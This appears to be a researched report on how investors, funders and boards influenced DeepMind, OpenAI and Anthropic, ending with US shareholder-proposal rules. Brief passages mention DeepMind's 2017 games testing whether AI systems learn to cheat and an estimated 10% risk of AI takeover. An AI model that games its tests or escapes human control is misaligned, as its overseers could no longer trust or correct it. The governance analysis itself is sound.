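In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main concern was delivering the next Gemini models. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that the laboratory now has to catch up without the two people most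 closely associated with its scientific identity. Hassabis said that he wanted time to influence what comes next, and he has called for a body within the US government to set standards for the most advanced models, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. He may achieve more that way, but any influence that the early investors still had at Google depended on their relationship with him, and he no longer manages the people who build the models.

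### Did early access shape the research?

Judging by board seats and contracts, the investors' influence ended with the sale. Tallinn has come close to saying so. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023, disappointed that the laboratories he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He had already given a reason in 2018, when he was backing almost only non-profits. He said that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that he respects Hassabis, whom he has known since about 2011, but is fairly sure that Hassabis spends much of his effort navigating Google's internal politics.

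The evidence for a longer influence is DeepMind's later research. *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break* (Meyer, 2017) describes a set of simple games that DeepMind researchers built in 2017 to test whether AI systems would learn to cheat. Few companies did such work at the time. In 2025 the laboratory published a long paper on the dangers of AGI, including the possibility that it could "permanently destroy humanity", as reported by Nolan (2025) in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. Google had no obvious commercial reason to ask for either, so the interest presumably came from inside DeepMind. Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the 2017 games, also had a personal link to Tallinn, having founded the Future of Life Institute with him and others in 2014.

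But Legg, another of those researchers, had already discussed the risks of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, before DeepMind existed. Founders with that outlook would probably have hired safety researchers whoever owned 1% of the company, and they may have welcomed Tallinn because they already agreed with him. Krakovna's link to Tallinn came through a charity and would have existed even if he had never bought a share. To show that his investment made a difference, a founder or early employee would need to name something DeepMind did because Tallinn asked for it, and nobody seems to have done so publicly. He may have slightly strengthened the founders' resolve, but people rarely document that sort of influence.

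Musk's access had a clearer effect, though not one DeepMind wanted. He and Hoffman attended the Ethics Board's meeting at SpaceX, heard DeepMind's plans, and "used what they had heard to double-cross him", in Mallaby's words about Hassabis. Within months Musk and others had founded OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis, who had hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best researchers into one team, now had a rival. Around 2019 OpenAI proposed that whichever laboratory got close to AGI first should tell the other, so that they could work together without cutting corners on safety. Hassabis declined. Mallaby is inclined to think a race between laboratories was inevitable, but his reviewer is not convinced. Musk no longer owned any of DeepMind when he attended the Ethics Board meeting, so his shares cannot have entitled him to be there.

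## What did a safety funder's board seat at OpenAI achieve?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about dangerous AI, had a seat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, but it is hard to name a decision that the seat changed. In 2023, directors with similar concerns fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors, who had no vote on the matter, got him reinstated within five days.

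### A seat in return for a grant

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to sell. It asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger offer of $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

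Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its relationship with OpenAI rather than from the work it funded. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations trying to build AI that would transform society. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

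The blogger Hoffman (2017) questioned the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. When a reader suggested that Open Philanthropy had $30 million to spend on AI and nowhere else to put it, he replied that this contradicted its published reasons. The seat was cheap by later standards, since Microsoft went on to invest more than 400 times as much without getting one. Karnofsky was also one of only four directors after Elon Musk left in early 2018, according to OpenAI's announcement.

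But a seat obtained this way is insecure. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors choose one another, and OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of them remove any director. Once Open Philanthropy had paid the grant, it had no shares to sell or vote if the other directors had wanted to remove Karnofsky.

Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". This is hard to answer because OpenAI already employed people who cared about safety. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Even without the grant, Christiano would probably have led OpenAI's alignment research, as he did until 2021, and Karnofsky could have learned a good deal about OpenAI at home. The money may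 only have let OpenAI wait a little longer before looking for investors.

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board, which included Karnofsky, kept control of the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, though not as Open Philanthropy's representative.

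### Why the board fired Altman

Three other directors resigned during 2023, leaving six. Two of the six were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On Friday 17 November these four all voted to fire Altman. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

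The examples came out in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft in spring 2026. The jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever testified that he had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). McCauley said Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model in India without a safety board's review, according to The Next Web. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

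An independent review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. For these directors, though, the two were hard to separate, because they relied on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was building and how it had tested it. McCauley testified that they doubted they could believe him, Piedmont Exedra reports.

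### How employees and investors reversed the decision

Altman learned of the vote minutes before the public did, and Microsoft had little more warning. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers resigned soon after.

On Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Thrive Capital and other investors also pushed for Altman's return, according to press reports at the time.

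On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. The board also approached Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to discuss it. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new laboratory at Microsoft.

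By the end of Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the software executive Bret Taylor joined, with Taylor as chairman.

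Nobody had outvoted the directors, and Nadella testified that Microsoft could have done nothing if they had ignored its suggestions for new members, according to American Bazaar. Microsoft's influence came from its contracts, under which it supplied the computers OpenAI needed and held a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved to Microsoft could therefore have carried on with much the same work. Nadella told an interviewer during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake. Luciano-Adams cites a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that gave the target return on its $13 billion investment as $92 billion.

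Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Many also sincerely wanted Altman back, and it is impossible to tell how many would have signed without the sale. But the Microsoft offer made threatening to resign much less risky.

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, because it made the threat of a mass departure believable. Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

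### Microsoft and the new board

Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Microsoft's executives by text on 21 November, according to GeekWire. Nadella objected to two people because of their ties to Google and Amazon. Altman proposed the three men who became the interim board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too unpredictable, and Nadella asked to speak to Summers that night. Nadella told the court that the old board could have ignored all of this. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem.

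American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates for OpenAI's board and that OpenAI initially chose none of them. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, joined in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat.

Nadella had demanded changes to OpenAI's governance at the height of the crisis, telling an interviewer that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*). Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. It gave up the position in July 2024, saying that it was satisfied with the new board's progress and no longer needed the role. A stronger reason was probably that competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union had been examining whether Microsoft had too much influence over OpenAI. Microsoft lost very little by leaving, since it kept the licence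 and OpenAI still depended on its computers.

OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024. The first, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, closed soon after Sutskever, who had helped lead it, left in May. At the end of the year OpenAI dissolved the second, which prepared for the risks of AGI. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Two directors who might have objected to the closures had already left the board, though the old board might have closed the teams too.

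### Money with conditions

Investors next used their money to change OpenAI's structure. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, reportedly with the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

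OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have given investors nearly everything they wanted. The nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding and spent the proceeds on charity, but it would have lost control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police the use of charitable assets, had the power to block the plan. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and completed a revised restructuring that October.

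Investors did get the financial terms they cared about. The old structure capped their profits, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the new structure abolished the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. Microsoft also gained rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which its first contracts had excluded.

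The attorneys general mainly protected the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power to choose the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would also be off that board within a year.

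### Who controls OpenAI in December 2026

The Foundation still controls OpenAI, although its share of the equity has shrunk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and the new shares reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22.5% and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%. Many accounts still give the older figures. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the directors through its Class N stock. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition critical of the restructuring, adds that California's attorney general is still investigating OpenAI.

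Nine of the Foundation's eleven announced directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Directors who serve on both boards may face a conflict between their two roles. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's shares alone were worth $140 billion at the end of 2025. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion, roughly 170 times what it gave in grants in 2025.

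Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, is the other Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, which he observes without a vote. He joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that AI companies should immediately stop some of their research on algorithms, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

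The Foundation now has a director at least as worried as Karnofsky was in 2017, and no funder had to pay for his seat. He also sits on a committee with explicit power to stop a release. But Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough unless the committee steps in. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such arrangements work because companies have to publish so little about them.

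### Was the structure or the board to blame?

Some people conclude from Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement in November 2023 that a board seat is worth little when employees and investors have billions of dollars at stake. The directors who fired him had clear legal authority and acted unanimously, but employees and investors with no board votes forced them to reverse the decision. When McCauley joined the board, she believed the nonprofit's structure would resist pressure from investors.

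Others blame the directors, also with good reason. The board gave staff no evidence of Altman's dishonesty, although it had Sutskever's report. Nadella asked for specifics, got none, and told the court that the affair was "amateur city". Even Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman, worked for his return. Toner has since said that the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to turn people against them if he found out. That explains why they kept quiet before the vote, but not why they said so little over the following weekend.

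A better-prepared board would probably have kept more staff. But it could not have taken away Microsoft's licence or computers, and Altman might still have left with several hundred people. The directors would then have controlled a much weaker OpenAI, while those researchers continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that giving in was less dangerous.

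Although investors were threatening to withhold billions of dollars, the attorneys general did better in 2025. Their authority did not depend on anyone at OpenAI staying in their job, and their terms were easier to accept because investors could still make money. If the safety committee halted an important model, by contrast, it would need employees to keep working for a company whose plans it had just upset, and it would directly cost investors money. In 2023 employees and investors were defending a company worth $86 billion, and it is now worth about ten times as much.

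## What influence do investors have at Anthropic?

Investors have put about $258 billion into Anthropic but have very little formal say over it. The company had raised $141 billion before its November listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and expects to keep another $117 billion from the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders wanted to limit investors' control from the beginning, and investors repeatedly agreed to this. Investors still have some influence, mostly because Anthropic keeps needing more money.

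### The first investors

Anthropic's first backers were unusually worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, the former DeepMind director, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested.

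Tallinn's formal position at Anthropic is unclear because the terms of his investment are not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops, does not list him among the members of the seven-seat board. He may have been a board observer, a role companies seldom announce. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to see a laboratory focused on safety but worried that funding one had also spread the technology to another company. He still owned shares when Anthropic was preparing to go public, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among those who stood to gain.

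Another director, Luke Muehlhauser, did come from a safety funder. He worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. As at OpenAI, it is hard to name a decision that his presence changed.

The first round probably mattered more for a clause in its investment documents. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. Investors who cared only about returns might have objected to giving board seats to people with no money in the company, but those who shared the founders' worries had less reason to resist. There is no sign that Tallinn or Moskovitz asked for the committee, and Anthropic dates the idea to its own founding.

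Anthropic's largest early investor, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had no votes, according to press reports. FTX invested about $500 million in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to work on AI risk, and went bankrupt that November. Its estate sold its roughly 8% stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, although that sum seems to have covered only the first two-thirds of the shares. The largest buyer was a firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. If the shares had carried votes, the bankruptcy would have transferred those votes from a donor who talked about safety to the highest bidders.

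### How the trust chooses directors

In 2023 Anthropic replaced the planned committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but Delaware also allows a trust to serve a purpose. This one shares the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has places for five trustees.

The trust gets its power from Class T stock, which Anthropic created after its third main funding round, in May 2023, and gave entirely to the trust. The stock is worth almost nothing as an investment, but its holder can elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each increase depended on the passage of time or on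 how much money the company had raised.

The final increase was due on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. These terms come from the company's charter, which a critic obtained from Delaware and discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The directors had some control over the timing, because the eight months began only when they made the determination. One reader of the post pointed out that Anthropic had already raised $13.7 billion by November 2024.

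The board later grew to seven members, and the trust elects four of them. It has chosen Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say who chose Liddell, but loops infers that it was the trust because every other seat is accounted for.

Directors chosen by the trust held a majority only briefly. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave them four of the seven seats, but Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. So for more than four months, the Amodeis and the investors' director could have won any vote by voting together. The trust could have restored the majority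 at any time by filling the seat.

Of the five original trustees, only the chairman, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Lichtenberg reports that, as of October, the others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining, but he was no longer on the list by October.

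None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who is, left the trust in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote, so if they don't value technical knowledge of AI risk, nobody outside the trust can easily make them recruit people who have it.

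Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Sources differ on whether the trustees can then stop such a step. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can block company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's October prospectus, the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be right if the trust blocks a decision by replacing the directors responsible. Replacing directors would be slow in a dispute about a release due the following week, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee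 can halt a release directly.

### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. Morley and colleagues describe this as a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees. The trustees could also agree a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors.

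*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that outsiders could not judge the failsafe because Anthropic had not published the size of the majority it required. If Amazon and Google held enough of the votes, a few profit-minded investors might be able to abolish the trust. The threat alone might keep trustees from annoying them. The post called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and argued that the company would already have done so if the details were reassuring.

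Anthropic does not seem to have answered the post directly. It had already defended the failsafe in its 2023 announcement, saying that new structures rarely work the first time and that it needed a way to repair this one. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, making the failsafe harder to use.

The critic's later reading of the charter was somewhat reassuring. Amending the charter to weaken the trust required the approval of three-quarters of the board as well as a large shareholder vote. On a board of five that meant four directors, so the trust's three directors could block any such change. But the trust agreement, a separate document with its own rules, was still secret. By October 2026 the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, and loops concluded that any such power must be in the agreement.

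Anthropic made the agreement public on 26 October 2026 as one of 33 exhibits to the S-1, its filing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Critics had been asking for it since 2024.

The fear that Amazon and Google would abolish the trust now looks mostly out of date, since their shares have no vote except where the law requires one. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trustees. If he is right, people with much of their own wealth in Anthropic's shares can override trustees who have no financial stake in the company. But many of them joined because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, and they might use the power against trustees who had become careless. With the founders' support, employees would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's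 staff did in 2023.

### What Amazon and Google received

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner. Those stakes were worth about $219 billion and $201 billion at the first day's valuation of $1.5 trillion. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, and court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google had no board seat or board observer.

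In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the investors had received shares, certain rights to part of the AI companies' revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to control decisions or to be an exclusive partner. The AI companies also had to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services, and the investors could see sensitive technical and business information. The report often doesn't specify which company held which right. It focused on competition, so it is poor evidence of whether anybody used these rights to make a model safer or to speed up its release.

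Anthropic's filings disclose some of the terms of Google's and Amazon's investments. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the targets. Amazon's agreement also limits its stake to 12%, which seems inconsistent with the 14.6% in the final prospectus, though the limit may not count every kind of share.

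A revenue target in a financing agreement can put pressure on a company without the investor making a demand. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for six months after a worrying safety test and missed its target as a result. Its agreement with Google would cut the money available, so Google would not have to tell it to hurry up. This pressure is weaker than it used to be. Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which left $10 billion still to come under the agreement. Losing that would hurt, but it is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in the listing.

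Other suppliers have similar arrangements. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of rent on its equipment. The debt pays 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a breach period. In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares. If AI development paused, an investor like this would sell fewer chips and its Anthropic shares would fall in value. As Zinner cautions, though, the contracts alone do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

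### What the listing changed

Before the listing, investors had one representative on the board. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 for investors in its third and later funding rounds, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital held it in October 2026. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either this director or 61% of the board. Three directors out of five is 60%, so even after the trust gained its majority, its directors would have needed the support of at least one other director to take those decisions.

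The investors then agreed to a structure that guaranteed them no board seats. The Information reported that Anthropic wanted to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*) and that it asked shareholders to approve the change (*Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Shareholders as a whole now elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. A representative of the investors can still sit on the board, but only if the founders or the trust want one.

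Investors may have accepted this because listing let them sell their shares, and because few of them wanted to fall out with founders who were making them rich. The public accepted it too, buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That includes the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale.

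| Class of share | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
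| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its stake, but an unrelated buyer of that stake generally could, though all Class A holders would still share the same 49.9%. Employees who join a competitor such as OpenAI lose their Class E shares, so they can no longer vote on Anthropic's affairs.

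Anthropic also tells buyers that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. These companies may skip some of the usual protections for outside shareholders, such as the requirement that most directors be independent of management. Anthropic's trust still provides some independence, but its directors do not answer to the public shareholders whom the rules are meant to protect.

Together, the founders own only about a tenth of the company. Each has roughly 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.4% of the total, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. If delaying a model reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, each founder would lose about $1.4 billion today, but less than $300 million after giving away those shares. Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning implies that a smaller stake should make a founder more willing to accept losses for the sake of caution. However, the founders may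 care just as much about the money their charities would lose, particularly if they think those charities will do a lot of good.

The S-1 does not suggest a company eager to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading, it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A prospectus has to reassure potential investors, so it may understate the founders' worries. But it also sets expectations, and shareholders who bought relying on this one would have reason to complain about a long voluntary pause.

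### Have investors pressed Anthropic over safety?

The one well-known case of an investor asking for more caution is Tallinn's support for the six-month pause in 2023. He signed the open letter calling for it, as did thousands of people who owned no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic did not pause, although Tallinn had led its first funding round less than two years earlier.

In early 2026, however, some investors pushed Anthropic to calm a dispute with the US government and find a compromise, according to press reports. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded with sanctions under two laws meant to keep risky suppliers out of government systems. The investors had a commercial motive, since the sanctions might scare off other customers. Anthropic kept both restrictions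 and sued the government in March.

These reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and urging a company to negotiate is milder than telling it to give in. Investors may also have had more success in private. But as far as is publicly known, Anthropic's founders have resisted pressure from shareholders in both directions, including when they had fewer votes than they have now.

Resisting investors may become harder if Anthropic needs to raise money again. It has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $71 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing and has about $248 billion with the proceeds. Revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, will cover some of the rest, and more if it keeps growing. If growth stalls, Anthropic will have to go back to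 investors, who could attach conditions to their money as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 and 2025.

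## How does a shareholder proposal get to a vote?

A shareholder too small to attach conditions to a company's funding can still put a question to all its other shareholders. In the United States, a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires listed companies to print qualifying proposals on their ballots. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted the rule in 1942 and proposed abolishing it in September 2026.

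### Filing a proposal

The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) set the current conditions for filing a proposal. A filer must have owned at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Before the change, $2,000 held for one year was enough. Shareholders may not combine their holdings to reach a threshold, and each person may file only one proposal per meeting.

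Nonvoting shares do not count, so people who own only Alphabet's Class C stock cannot file a proposal. People who bought Anthropic shares when trading began in November 2026 will not qualify until November 2027 at the earliest, and those with only a few thousand dollars' worth must wait until 2029.

The proposal and its supporting argument may total no more than 500 words. They must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting. The filer must also offer times to discuss the proposal, keep the shares until the meeting, and present the proposal there or send someone to do it.

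On 12 September 2023, the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which are linked to the main federation of American trade unions, filed an AI proposal for Apple's February 2024 shareholder meeting. They asked Apple to report on how it used AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. In their supporting statement, they cited biased personnel decisions, mass layoffs, privacy and deepfakes, and argued that ethical guidelines could help Apple avoid labour disputes like the 2023 Hollywood strikes.

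### How a company tries to exclude it

A company may leave out a proposal if the filer broke a procedural rule, for instance by missing the deadline or failing to prove ownership. It may also leave one out on any of thirteen grounds related to its content. The best known ground covers proposals about "ordinary business", which the rule leaves to managers.

The SEC's 1998 guidance gives two reasons to treat a proposal as ordinary business. Some tasks, such as hiring staff or choosing suppliers, are so basic to running a company that shareholders can't practically oversee them. A proposal may also micromanage the company, either by probing complex matters that shareholders as a group are in no position to judge or by dictating exactly how to carry out a policy. A proposal about day-to-day business can still go on the ballot if it focuses on a sufficiently important social issue, but not if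 it micromanages.

People who want to reduce AI risk therefore have to choose carefully how detailed to make a proposal. If they ask a company to report on "AI", its lawyers can reply that the request covers everything the company does. If they ask it to test each new model for three months before release, its lawyers will probably call that micromanagement.

Apple's law firm, Gibson Dunn, sent the SEC's staff a "no-action" request on 23 October 2023. In such a request, a company asks the staff to confirm that they won't recommend enforcement action if it leaves a shareholder proposal out of its proxy materials. The staff's replies aren't binding, but they were long a key factor in which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

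The SEC (2024) published the correspondence, which contains both sides' arguments. Apple's lawyers wrote that AI was integral to "virtually every one of its products", so the report could cover anything from product research to the energy used in its buildings. They pointed out that the staff usually let companies exclude proposals about their choice of technology, and had done so in 2014 when a shareholder wanted the utility PG&E to offer customers analog electricity meters. They added that bias and layoffs were old problems that could arise without AI. They accepted that some uses of AI raised important social issues but denied that this proposal focused on them. They also called the proposal micromanagement because it asked about every use of AI in the business.

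The filers replied in November that Congress had held several hearings on AI that year and that companies including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had already published ethical guidelines. They cited earlier cases in which the staff had refused to let Amazon exclude proposals on facial recognition, or let Alphabet exclude one on military and police uses of its AI. They had deliberately left "AI" undefined so that Apple's board could decide what to publish. They were asking Apple only to disclose the guidelines it had, not to adopt particular ones.

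On 3 January 2024 the staff sided with the filers, finding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company". The decision made it harder to dismiss AI as just another technology. But the staff did not explain which arguments had persuaded them, so the decision offered little guidance on whether a more technical proposal, such as one on testing models for dangerous abilities, would survive a similar challenge.

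The staff also denied Disney's request to exclude an AI proposal. Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO hoped the two decisions would lead to agreements with the companies, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024). The Apple proposal went to a shareholder vote in February and failed with about 37% support.

### Negotiation, the vote and filing again

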